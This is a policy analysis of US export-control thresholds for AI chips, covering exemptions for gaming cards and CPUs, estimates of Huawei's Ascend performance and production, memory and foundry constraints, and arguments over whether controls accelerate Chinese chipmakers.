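BIS announced the 4,800 threshold on 7 October 2022, and the RTX 4090 went on sale five days later, so the crossing time for the best gaming card was less than a week. The card stayed outside the control until BIS dropped the link-speed condition a year later. BIS then also created what Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023), a trade law firm, described as a notification requirement for a small number of high-end gaming chips.

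Server central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary programs, reached the thresholds with less publicity. When BIS listed the chip types it meant to control, it named graphics processors and several kinds of AI chip but not CPUs, though it did name CPUs in a separate, much looser anti-terrorism control that it updated at the same time. CSET infers that BIS either did not intend to cover CPUs or did not expect them to reach the thresholds for years. But the legal test is the performance number, so a CPU above the threshold needs a licence whatever BIS intended.

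CSET reviewed more than 900 AI chip products and found that 13 of Intel's Xeon processors probably needed advance notice for sale to China. Three Tachyum processors and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full licence. Most of these products reached volume production only in 2024, and CSET expected the share of controlled CPUs to rise.

Intel and others have added circuits for multiplying tables of numbers to their CPUs, because moving data between a CPU and the separate AI chips it directs takes time, and separate chips are harder to program. Some cloud companies now use CPUs in place of AI chips. Alibaba Cloud advertised Intel's fifth-generation Xeons for running AI models, and the South Korean company Naver was moving some of its AI applications from Nvidia chips to Xeons. These are ordinary processors that companies buy for every kind of work, but they have also become somewhat useful for the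 work that BIS wants to restrict.

### Exempting chips by purpose

BIS can remove gaming cards from the control based on their purpose instead of their performance, as its 2023 exemption does for cards with a TPP below 4,800. This requires little paperwork and preserves the thresholds for data-centre chips. But it depends on what the seller intended, and a buyer can use the card for something else.

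The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (S. 4456), which six senators introduced in April 2026, would write a similar exemption into law without the 4,800 ceiling. No gaming card would ever cross the threshold, so regulators would not need to forecast how fast these cards improve. But the RTX 5090 already has a higher TPP than the A100, the data-centre chip that the first rule set out to control, and its successors will move further ahead. The bill would not cancel BIS's own control on such cards, but it would remove them from the category that Congress wants BIS to restrict.

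### Requiring notice instead of a licence

For chips of intermediate risk, BIS uses licence exceptions, which let an exporter ship a listed product without applying for a licence if the sale meets set conditions. One such exception, Notified Advanced Computing, covers mid-range data-centre chips and top gaming cards. If the buyer is in China or another country under an American arms embargo, the exporter must give BIS 25 days' notice.

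The same exception covered sales of these chips to some other countries on BIS's list, but those sales needed no notice. Akin's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* explains that in April 2024 BIS gave them a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized. The new exception excludes data-centre chips in the top band. BIS (2024) also applied it to transfers within China that need no notice. A distributor there can therefore pass on a gaming card without telling BIS, so BIS learns much more about how many cards arrive in China than about who ends up with them.

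Notice is less work than a licence for everyone, but every sale still waits nearly a month, and somebody at BIS has to read the form. CSET likens the procedure to an expedited licence. The burden also grows as the thresholds age. In return, BIS gets a record of what Chinese buyers are ordering, which an outright exemption would not provide. That record is probably worth the trouble for server processors and top gaming cards, but it would be worth much less for the budget cards that will reach 4,800 in three to seven years.

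### Exempting central processors

S. 4456 would also exclude CPUs if they are "not graphics processing units or similar products". According to CSET, the drawback is that Chinese companies could buy more chips for running AI models and move the AI chips that now do that work to training new ones.

Keeping CPUs under control also has drawbacks. Intel and AMD would probably make weaker versions for China by switching off the AI circuits, which is quick to do. Intel disabled such circuits in its 2021 Alder Lake processors, first through an update to the chip's built-in instructions and later physically. But Chinese customers might see a control on the fastest CPUs as a warning about the rest and switch early to domestic designers such as Loongson, T-Head and HiSilicon. Intel earned 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China, but that figure covers more than server chips, so it overstates what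 a control on a few Xeons would put at risk.

American firms could easily switch off the AI circuits in their CPUs, so a control on CPUs would mostly deny China those circuits and not the processors themselves. This is a reasonable outcome if CPUs remain a minor way to run AI, as evidence from Alibaba and Naver suggests they still were when CSET wrote.

A blanket exemption would also need a definition of a CPU that chip designers couldn't easily get around. Tachyum builds a large matrix processor into every core of its chips. CSET includes Tesla's D1 in its list of CPUs, although Tesla designed that chip to train AI models. If CPUs were exempt, a designer would have good reason to add a few general-purpose cores to an AI chip and call it a CPU. BIS would then have to decide case by case what "similar products" means.

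If BIS keeps the control, CSET recommends that it state how to calculate a CPU's score and give chip factories a warning sign that works for CPUs. The existing warning sign depends on high-bandwidth memory, which very few CPUs use. CSET also recommends that BIS check the licences through which Chinese firms obtain other companies' CPU designs, since a firm that can license a design has less need to import the chip.

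### Raising the threshold

Under the formula, each time BIS doubles the threshold, the threshold lasts longer by the time chip performance takes to double, which is 1.43 years for data-centre chips and about 3.4 years for top gaming cards. A threshold of 9,600 would exempt the RTX 5090 and probably its successor, but also every data-centre chip that scores below 9,600.

BIS has not raised the licence threshold of 4,800 since setting it more than four years ago. When it revised the rule in 2023, press reports suggested updates at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the newest rule, from November 2026, leaves the technical parameters for chips unchanged.

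The January 2026 change applied a higher threshold, 21,000, to the licence review policy. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that chips such as the H200 get the more favourable review only if they are shipped from the United States and an independent laboratory there tests them before export. Shipments of the same chips from other countries still face a presumption of denial. So BIS relaxed its treatment of powerful data-centre chips without removing any ordinary product from the list.

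### The industry's complaint

Chipmakers argue that the export control system is too slow to keep up with the technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the American chip industry's revenue, made this objection to the AI Diffusion Rule in April 2025. It complained that the rule would control a wide range of mainstream products, including older chips used in gaming, education and agriculture. Some of its members had seen the TPP of their products rise nearly fourfold in two years and expected it to double or triple again.

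A fourfold rise in two years means doubling every year, which is faster than Del Sozzo and colleagues found even for the best chip of each year. The association was describing "some" members and has an interest in choosing the fastest, but the figure is plausible for a company moving from one generation to the next. It was criticizing the limit on an exception for small shipments, which allowed each customer outside the embargoed countries up to 26.9 million TPP a year. The association called this limit "already outdated". It would have covered about 1,700 H100s but only about 480 B300s, even though a customer with an ordinary business need might want as many chips as before.

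According to Holland & Knight, the exception was among the parts of the Diffusion Rule that BIS removed in November 2026. The complaint still applies to the 4,800 threshold, which is also fixed and has been in place longer.

### Abuse of a consumer exemption

Any exemption for ordinary products gives people a reason to make a dangerous product look ordinary. Buyers can also use real gaming cards for AI, as some in China reportedly do with the RTX 4090. A performance ceiling on the exemption limits the damage from this misuse by limiting how powerful an exempt card can be.

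A Chinese designer can also send a foreign factory a chip design and say that it is for consumer products, and the factory has only the designer's word for it. In January 2025 BIS responded by requiring factories to presume that any advanced logic chip they make is a controlled data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that this treats chips as data-centre products whatever their real use, and that a factory barred from relying on the designer's specifications cannot calculate a chip's TPP.

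A factory can overcome the presumption by showing that a chip has few enough transistors. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* gives the limits for packaged chips without high-bandwidth memory as fewer than 35 billion transistors for shipments in 2027 and fewer than 40 billion from 2029. BIS did build growth into this rule, but the limit rises only about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it in about ten years. That is slower than any growth rate in this section, including memory's. If consumer chips gain transistors faster than that, more of them will cross this limit each year too.

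In November 2026 BIS tightened the rule again. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the remaining ways to overcome the presumption now depend on where the designer or its parent company is based. For designers in China and other listed countries that BIS has not approved, a low transistor count no longer helps overcome it. In effect, BIS trusts a consumer label from some countries but not others. This protects the exemption from the designers most likely to abuse it, but a Chinese company with a genuine phone or laptop chip must get a licence before a foreign factory can ship it.

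## Estimating what foreign designers can make, and how many

Manufacturers publish the speed of their gaming cards, so predicting when the cards will reach a threshold takes little more than a growth rate. Foreign rivals' progress is harder to predict because they seldom publish how many working chips they make or how well those chips run. Under the American test for foreign availability, a rival product must be available "in sufficient quantities" to make the control ineffective, the Institute for Progress (IFP) notes. In April 2025 IFP applied this test to the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's newest AI chip. IFP put the chip's inference performance at about 60 per cent of the H100's, estimated that Huawei had parts for around a million of them, and concluded that this was too few to meet the test.

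An official needs to estimate the best foreign chip's published performance, its performance in real work, the performance of large systems that link many of these chips, and how many the maker can produce each year. How Huawei compares with Nvidia depends on the measure. One 910C has about 31 per cent of the total processing performance (TPP) of Nvidia's B200, but Huawei's system of 384 910Cs has 67 per cent more computing power than Nvidia's standard rack of 72 B200s. All the AI chips that Huawei will make in 2026 add up to less than 4 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia will ship.

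### Published performance

The TPP figures below come from the speeds that Huawei and Nvidia publish at 4, 8 or 16 bits. Epoch AI lists the speeds of the 950 series and most of the Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* covers the 960 series and Nvidia's Rubin. The 910C figures are the system totals in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, divided by the system's 384 chips. The 910B has one processor die and the 910C has two, so the table gives the 910B half the 910C's figures.

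| Date | Huawei chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Nvidia's best chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Ascend 910B | about 6,000 | about 1,600 | B200 | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| 2025 | Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 3,200 | B300 | about 55,000 | 8,000 |
| Early 2026 | Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1,600 | B300 | about 55,000 | 8,000 |
| Late 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 | Rubin | 140,000 | 22,000 |
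| Early 2027 (plan) | Ascend 960DT | 16,000 | 9,600 | Rubin | 140,000 | 22,000 |
| Third quarter 2027 (plan) | Ascend 960PR | 32,000 | 2,400 | Rubin | 140,000 | 22,000 |
| Late 2028 (plan) | Ascend 970 | about 32,000 | 14,400 | Rubin Ultra | about 150,000 | about 31,000 |

Every chip in the table exceeds the 4,800 threshold, but Huawei's score fell by a third between 2025 and 2026. According to Epoch AI, this is because Huawei shrank the two processor dies in each chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres so that more of them would work.

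The newer chip, the 950, is better than its TPP suggests. The 910C has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format that many developers now use. If it processes them at its 16-bit speed, it does about 780 trillion operations a second, compared with about 1,000 trillion for the 950. A regulator who tracked only TPP would have concluded in 2026 that Chinese chips were getting worse.

The 960PR's planned TPP of 32,000 comes entirely from very fast 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, its TPP would be 16,000, the same as the 960DT's.

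Nvidia's Rubin has 17.5 times the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 950. If Huawei delivers the 960DT on time, that ratio will halve to just under nine until Nvidia releases its next chip. Huawei's lag in years barely changes, though. Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend chip close to the B200, which would put Huawei about four years behind in late 2028.

Huawei's record gives officials only partial reason to trust these plans. It had the 950PR in volume production in early 2026 and has brought the 960DT forward by three quarters. But it has a reason to announce ambitious plans, because it wants customers to wait for its chips, and its plans for large systems have gone beyond what it has demonstrated. The 970 also has a manufacturing problem, because its process will probably fit only about 20 per cent more transistors into the same area. Most of the planned gain therefore has to come from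 bigger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits in its AI chips in 2030, while Nvidia expects to do so in 2028.

### What the chips achieve in use

On 1 December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, along with data from live traffic. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*, half of users waited no more than 277 milliseconds for the first piece of an answer on Huawei's chips, compared with 205 milliseconds on an unnamed rival chip. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, each Huawei card brought in about 118 yuan an hour in revenue, roughly 37 per cent of the rival chip's revenue.

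TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* compares the 950DT with an Nvidia chip of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The 950DT handled about a third as much text as the Nvidia chip when reading the user's prompt, which mostly needs arithmetic, and about 30 per cent as much when writing the answer, which mostly needs memory bandwidth. On paper, the 950DT has a fifth of the B200's TPP and half its memory bandwidth, and its real performance at both stages fell between those two ratios.

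A chip's real performance depends heavily on software. DeepSeek raised the speed at which each card generates answers from about 2,500 to 6,800 tokens (pieces of words) a second, 2.75 times as fast on the same hardware. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had earlier estimated that one Blackwell chip was worth four Ascends. An estimate of real performance can go out of date within months, even though the chip's data sheet stays the same.

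DeepSeek is also an unusually favourable case. It rewrote much of its code for Huawei's chips and spread the model over 64 cards to use the fast links between them. Most companies would do worse, though they can now start from DeepSeek's published code. DeepSeek still supports Nvidia chips, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*.

The performance of Huawei's Ascend chips is much less certain for training than for inference. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei says the 950DT has done well in training tests and expects many Chinese developers to start training on it in 2027. Until some of them publish results, it is reasonable to count a 950DT as about a third of a Blackwell chip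 for inference and less than that for training.

### Systems

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips with optical cables. According to Tom's Hardware, the system performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's rack of 72 B200s, and has 2.1 times the rack's memory bandwidth. It draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for the rack.

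The extra electricity matters less in China, where power is plentiful and cheap. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), customers have installed more than 1,000 of the 910C systems. If each has 384 chips, together they contain at least 384,000, more than half of the 910Cs Huawei made in 2025.

Comparing systems by adding up the performance of their chips overstates the advantage of the larger one. In Nvidia's rack, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is designed for up to 8,192 chips, and at that size data between distant chips has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei doesn't publish the figures that would show how much this slows the system. The version it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips.

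A regulator can block the sale of better chips to China, but a Chinese company with enough weaker chips, electricity and network equipment can still build a powerful system. A chip threshold has little direct effect on this strategy, so the number of chips matters a great deal.

### Yearly volume

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Huawei had shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of the year, up from a little over 300,000 in the first half of 2025, which gave it 28 per cent of the Chinese market. The 572,000 figure comes from a report by the market research firm IDC that Reuters had seen (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*).

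The figure counts shipments, which can include chips made earlier, and the article doesn't break it down by model. The combined TPP of the 572,000 chips would equal that of about 290,000 H100s if all were 950PRs, or about 450,000 if all were 910Cs. Analysts call these units H100-equivalents.

Doubling IDC's half-year figure gives about 1.14 million chips for 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million, which requires a much stronger second half. That is plausible because full-scale shipments of the 950PR were due in the second half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecast in April that Chinese companies would ship 2.12 million high-end chips in 2026, more than half of them Huawei's.

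Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce a quarter as many chips but less than a twenty-fifth of the computing power. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) reports a lower estimate from IFP of 1 to 2 per cent of American output. Even the top of Epoch AI's range for Huawei is 6 per cent.

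Other Chinese designers add a useful but smaller amount. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives these shipments for 2025, and IDC's market shares imply the figures for early 2026:

| Designer | Shipments in 2025 | First half of 2026 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 140,000 |
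| Cambricon | 116,000 | 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 80,000 |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 60,000 |

Cambricon is growing fastest of the four smaller firms. Caixin Global's *China's AI chipmakers are turning self-reliance into sales* (2026) reports that its revenue and profit both more than doubled in the first half of 2026. But the four firms largely compete with Huawei for the same Chinese factory space and memory, so adding their growth plans to Huawei's would overstate total output.

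### Checking the count from space

Satellite images offer a partial check on these estimates. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026. Epoch AI measures the rooftop cooling equipment, calculates how much heat it can remove, and infers how much power the chips draw. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* adds that the H100-equivalent figure corresponds to about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

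That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, almost exactly the CloudMatrix 384's average, so the power and chip figures fit together. This match is weaker evidence about Huawei's total output, because Epoch AI used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside. The pictures are most useful for timing. One building began operating in June 2025, another by May 2026 and a third by August 2026, and Epoch AI expects a fourth in December. A long delay between finishing a building and running its cooling towers would suggest that Huawei is short of chips.

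The site is one of Huawei's largest, yet it has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Manufacturing at SMIC

SMIC is China's leading contract chipmaker and makes the processor dies for the 950 series. American and allied controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, so it uses older machines and prints each layer in several passes. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

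The repeated passes also create more defects. Yield is the share of dies that work, and the standard approximation is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Yield falls exponentially with die area, so defects reduce the yield of large dies far more. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a 70 per cent yield. At the same defect rate, a die of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of 12 per cent.

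The same defect rate shows why Huawei shrank its dies. A die of 665 square millimetres would have a yield of about 18 per cent, and one of 400 square millimetres about 35 per cent. Ignoring waste at the edges, a standard wafer (the silicon disc that factories cut into dies) would produce about 19 good large dies or 62 good small ones. Each small die has a lower TPP, but together they would provide more than twice as much computing power per wafer. These figures are illustrative, and designers can still use some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts. But they suggest that Huawei accepted a lower TPP per chip to get more total computing power.

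Defects probably don't limit the number of chips, though. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated SMIC's yield at 26 per cent in September 2026, against 90 per cent at TSMC (Heffernan, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*). At that yield, the dies for all the 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 3,900 wafers a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month for 2026. Even if half the finished packages failed, Huawei would need about an eighth of that capacity. SMIC's equipment limits how powerful Chinese chips can be much more than how many China can make.

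### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is the tighter limit on volume. A 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and until recently almost all of it came from South Korea. The United States announced its HBM control on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates. Chinese firms ended up with about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They had nearly six months' warning of the rule because news of the plan had leaked.

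Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will use up the last of this stockpile in 2026. It splits Huawei's production for the year by where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably from the Chinese firm CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese firms CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
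| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory. Huawei could make the other 990,000, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, with Chinese memory. Three-quarters of those would have the slower kind of memory, which suits processing prompts better than generating answers.

The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate, and Epoch AI calls them speculative. It looked at two distributors of Samsung memory with unexplained jumps in revenue, treated the excess revenue as coming from smuggling, and converted it to a quantity of memory at an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte.

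Future growth depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects it to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei, relying only on Chinese HBM, could then make just under a million H100-equivalents a year, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. The shortage of memory would by then limit Huawei less than in 2026, and the weakness of its processors would limit it more. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times, and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory, up from 2.7 times.

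The Chinese government's requests support this analysis. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

### Dies from foreign factories

Huawei also got processor dies from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC in violation of American controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. IFP estimates over two million dies. Epoch AI traces part of the supply to Sophgo, through which Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024.

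Engineers who took apart a 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory inside. SMIC also makes dies for the 910C, but the chip's TPP of 12,500 at least partly reflects Huawei's access to foreign parts. The 950's TPP of 8,000 is a safer figure for indigenous production, meaning chips that a country both designs and manufactures. A regulator who based a threshold on the 910C would count illegally acquired parts as Chinese manufacturing ability.

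Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC's role extends beyond the Ascend, and that Huawei still uses shell companies to have its network switches and server processors made there. If so, SMIC has more capacity for AI chips than its own order book would suggest.

### How past forecasts have done

On 12 June 2025, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips in 2025 was "at or below 200,000" (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). He also warned against "a false sense of security" (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025).

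Huawei made about four times as many chips as Kessler forecast. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 in September 2025, Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, and the Chinese news site Guancha reported 812,000 shipped. These figures may not be fully independent, since Epoch AI uses data from Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, elsewhere. But IDC's count alone is enough to reject Kessler's forecast, because it has Huawei shipping more than 300,000 chips by the end of June, less than three weeks after he spoke.

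Kessler didn't say how Commerce reached its figure. Commerce may have counted only what Chinese factories could make and left out the TSMC dies. That would be a sensible way to measure domestic production, but a poor guide to how many chips Chinese buyers could get that year.

IFP's April 2025 forecast was more accurate. It expected the stockpiles to support about one million 910Cs, and Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 and 2026 add up to 1.04 million. News reports were less accurate. Bloomberg's sources expected 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Epoch AI estimates 610,000 for 2025 and 430,000 for 2026, so Huawei reached that level a year early, and production then fell as the parts ran out.

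SemiAnalysis forecast Huawei's Ascend production correctly for 2025 but not for 2026. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 unless it smuggled in more memory, because CXMT would supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. That HBM forecast is close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 240,000. But SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei designed half of its 2026 production around that memory and shipped 572,000 chips in six months.

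The two largest mistakes both came from leaving out a source of parts, not from misjudging how fast a known factory would grow. Commerce seems to have missed or excluded the TSMC dies, and SemiAnalysis ruled out the slower memory. Even after listing every known source of parts, a forecaster should assume that Huawei will find at least one more.

### State money

The Chinese government helps fund domestic chip production and steers demand toward Chinese chips. Big Fund III, a state investment fund, put $2 billion into CXMT. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, raised $2.8 billion, and Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. Regulators have told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, Heffernan reports, citing Reuters. Companies must also ask Beijing before importing the Nvidia chips that Washington allows.

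State subsidies make cost a poor guide to how many chips foreign designers can make. A commercial factory might give up on a product with a yield of 26 per cent, but a state that wants domestic chips for strategic reasons can cover the loss, however much American controls influenced that decision. Forecasters should look for limits that money can't quickly remove, such as the supply of lithography machines and HBM.

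Guaranteed demand also makes shipments hard to interpret as evidence of quality, because a state-funded data centre may buy Ascends only because it must, whether or not they can replace Nvidia chips. Prices are more informative. Prices for the 950PR reportedly rose about 20 per cent in 2026, and Huawei admits that it can't meet demand, so at least some customers want more chips than the government requires them to buy.

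### Where American legal reach ends

Because TSMC and Samsung use American tools, BIS can restrict which Chinese-designed chips they make. In June 2026 David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute who favours tight controls, warned senators that a loophole might still let Chinese companies order advanced chips from these manufacturers.

The November 2026 rule appears to close this gap. Holland & Knight explains that chip factories and packaging companies anywhere in the world now need a licence to transfer certain chips in the top 3A090 band unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or in two BIS country groups, made up mostly of American allies, can be authorized. Chinese companies such as Cambricon and Alibaba can't be authorized. Israeli companies can't be either, so an Israeli designer without individual approval faces immediate disruption.

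The licence requirement covers chips above the threshold, so the same threshold limits both what Nvidia may sell to China and what Chinese designers may order from TSMC. TSMC must first show that a designer's chip falls below it. Raising the threshold would let more American chips into China, and would also let Chinese designers use better factories than SMIC's for chips up to the new limit.

BIS has no such power over factories inside China. It can only slow their production by restricting the tools, parts and memory they still import, and other governments control much of that supply.

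Patel and colleagues report that in September 2025 the Dutch company ASML could still sell China lithography machines capable of making SMIC's generation of chips. They add that Japan and the Netherlands have often matched new American controls about six months late, or not at all. For example, HBM, a stacked memory, needs tiny vertical channels etched through each layer, and Epoch AI finds that American controls cover the etching machines of the American company Lam Research but not those of its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron.

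In 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on Chinese companies on its trade blacklist to any business they owned at least half of, then shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Feith says that dozens of factories reportedly making restricted chips for Huawei are still not on the list. Any forecast of Chinese output has to assume which companies the US will restrict, and a trade deal could quickly change that.

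### Low, central and high estimates

A single number would hide this uncertainty, so a regulator should make low, central and high estimates and write down in advance what evidence would show each to be wrong. The estimates also matter to legislators because the SCALE Act, a bill in Congress, includes a 25 per cent volume test.

One way to estimate Huawei's 2027 production is to start with the chips it could make using Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's figures imply about 120,000 H100-equivalents of these in 2026 and just under a million in 2028, and a constant growth rate between those years gives about 340,000 for 2027. The low estimate counts only these chips, on the view that chips with slow memory are not comparable to anything a regulator would refuse to sell. The central estimate adds 750,000 chips with slow memory, the same number as in 2026. The high estimate adds twice as many slow-memory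 chips, plus smuggled HBM at the 2025 level.

| Estimate | Best chip in volume by the end of 2027 (TPP) | Output in H100-equivalents | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 (950 series) | about 350,000 | Chinese developers run their main models on chips with slow memory, or the 960DT ships widely |
| Central | 16,000 (960DT) | about 700,000 | Shipments in the first half of 2027 fall far from 700,000 chips, or engineers find a lot of new foreign memory inside Ascends |
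| High | 32,000 (960PR) | about 1.2 million | Customers have no 960DTs by mid-2027, or CXMT's HBM production falls well short of 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 |

The central estimate is lower than Epoch AI's 880,000 for 2026 because the stockpile will be gone. The high estimate is about three and a half times the low one. The Commerce Department was off by a slightly larger factor in 2025, so officials should take the high estimate seriously. Even the high estimate is only about 5 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

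The estimates leave out smuggled Nvidia chips. Feith cites a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, possibly more than Huawei made in that time. Those chips add to Chinese companies' computing capacity, but they aren't evidence that China can replace American products. If BIS counted them as foreign supply and raised the threshold in response, smuggling would loosen the controls.

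Either the performance or the quantity column can also be wrong on its own. Huawei could deliver the 960PR on time but make only a few thousand, or make two million 950s and delay its later chips. A regulator should check both columns every six months, when new shipment figures come out, and test the assumptions behind them with teardowns and satellite images.

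## Judging whether a threshold speeds up foreign designers

The estimates of Huawei's future production take American policy as given. But a threshold changes what Chinese companies can buy, so it may also change how fast Chinese chips improve. Some critics think this effect is strong enough to make a strict threshold fail sooner than a loose one.

### The feedback argument

The argument has five steps.

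1. A control stops Nvidia, the leading seller, from offering its best chips in China.
2. Chinese AI companies buy from Huawei, Cambricon and other local designers instead, although their chips are worse.
3. The designers spend the extra revenue on research. Their customers' engineers find faults and adapt AI software to the new chips.
4. Chinese chips improve sooner than they would have if Nvidia had still been competing.
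5. A Chinese chip as good as the ones BIS refuses to license arrives earlier, and the threshold stops denying buyers anything.

If a control speeds up Chinese designers, the crossing-time formula can be used to estimate how much sooner their chips reach the threshold. Suppose the best chip made in volume in China has a TPP of 8,000, like Huawei's 950 series, and the threshold is 21,000, which is 1.4 doublings away. If Chinese chips double in TPP every two years while Nvidia competes, they reach the threshold in 2.8 years. If they double every year and a half without Nvidia's competition, they reach it in 2.1 years, about eight months sooner. Both doubling times are invented. Researchers can't measure both real ones, because they can only observe Chinese designers working under the controls.

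### Who makes it

Nvidia (2026) makes the argument to its investors, writing in its quarterly report for the period to July 2026 that its exclusion from China's data-centre market had "helped our competitors build larger developer and customer ecosystems to challenge us worldwide". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in August 2025 that American technology should support Chinese AI developers, to "help make the American tech stack the global standard", according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). On the same call he valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, so Nvidia has a large financial interest in the argument.

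Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that some American officials seem to have concluded in late 2025 that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's push for independence. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Under Secretary Kessler said controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

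In *H200*, the technology policy analyst James Lewis argues that heavy-handed controls have often weakened American technology since the 1980s, because officials underestimated both the damage to American firms and what other countries could develop. He advises capturing the market.

Del Sozzo and colleagues, who mainly study the growth of chip performance, see little current or historical evidence that a performance gap created by controls lasts long. This claim is weaker than the feedback argument, because Chinese designers could close the gap while advancing at the same speed as they would have without controls. In that case, the controls would still deny China better chips until its designers caught up.

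### The case against

Feith gives the fullest rebuttal in his Senate testimony, where he said, "Reducing controls would not prevent Chinese indigenization – it would subsidize it." He argues that Beijing wanted self-reliance for strategic and military reasons long before the chip controls. China came to dominate or supply itself in solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail and drones without comparable American controls. He also argues that Chinese chipmakers lack time, tools and expertise, and that Beijing would not give up on them even if China bought American chips.

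Feith also objects to judging the policy by Nvidia's market share in China. A Chinese company that buys American chips can use them immediately to train better models and build cloud services, then sell both in other countries. American model developers and cloud companies would lose business while Nvidia gained it.

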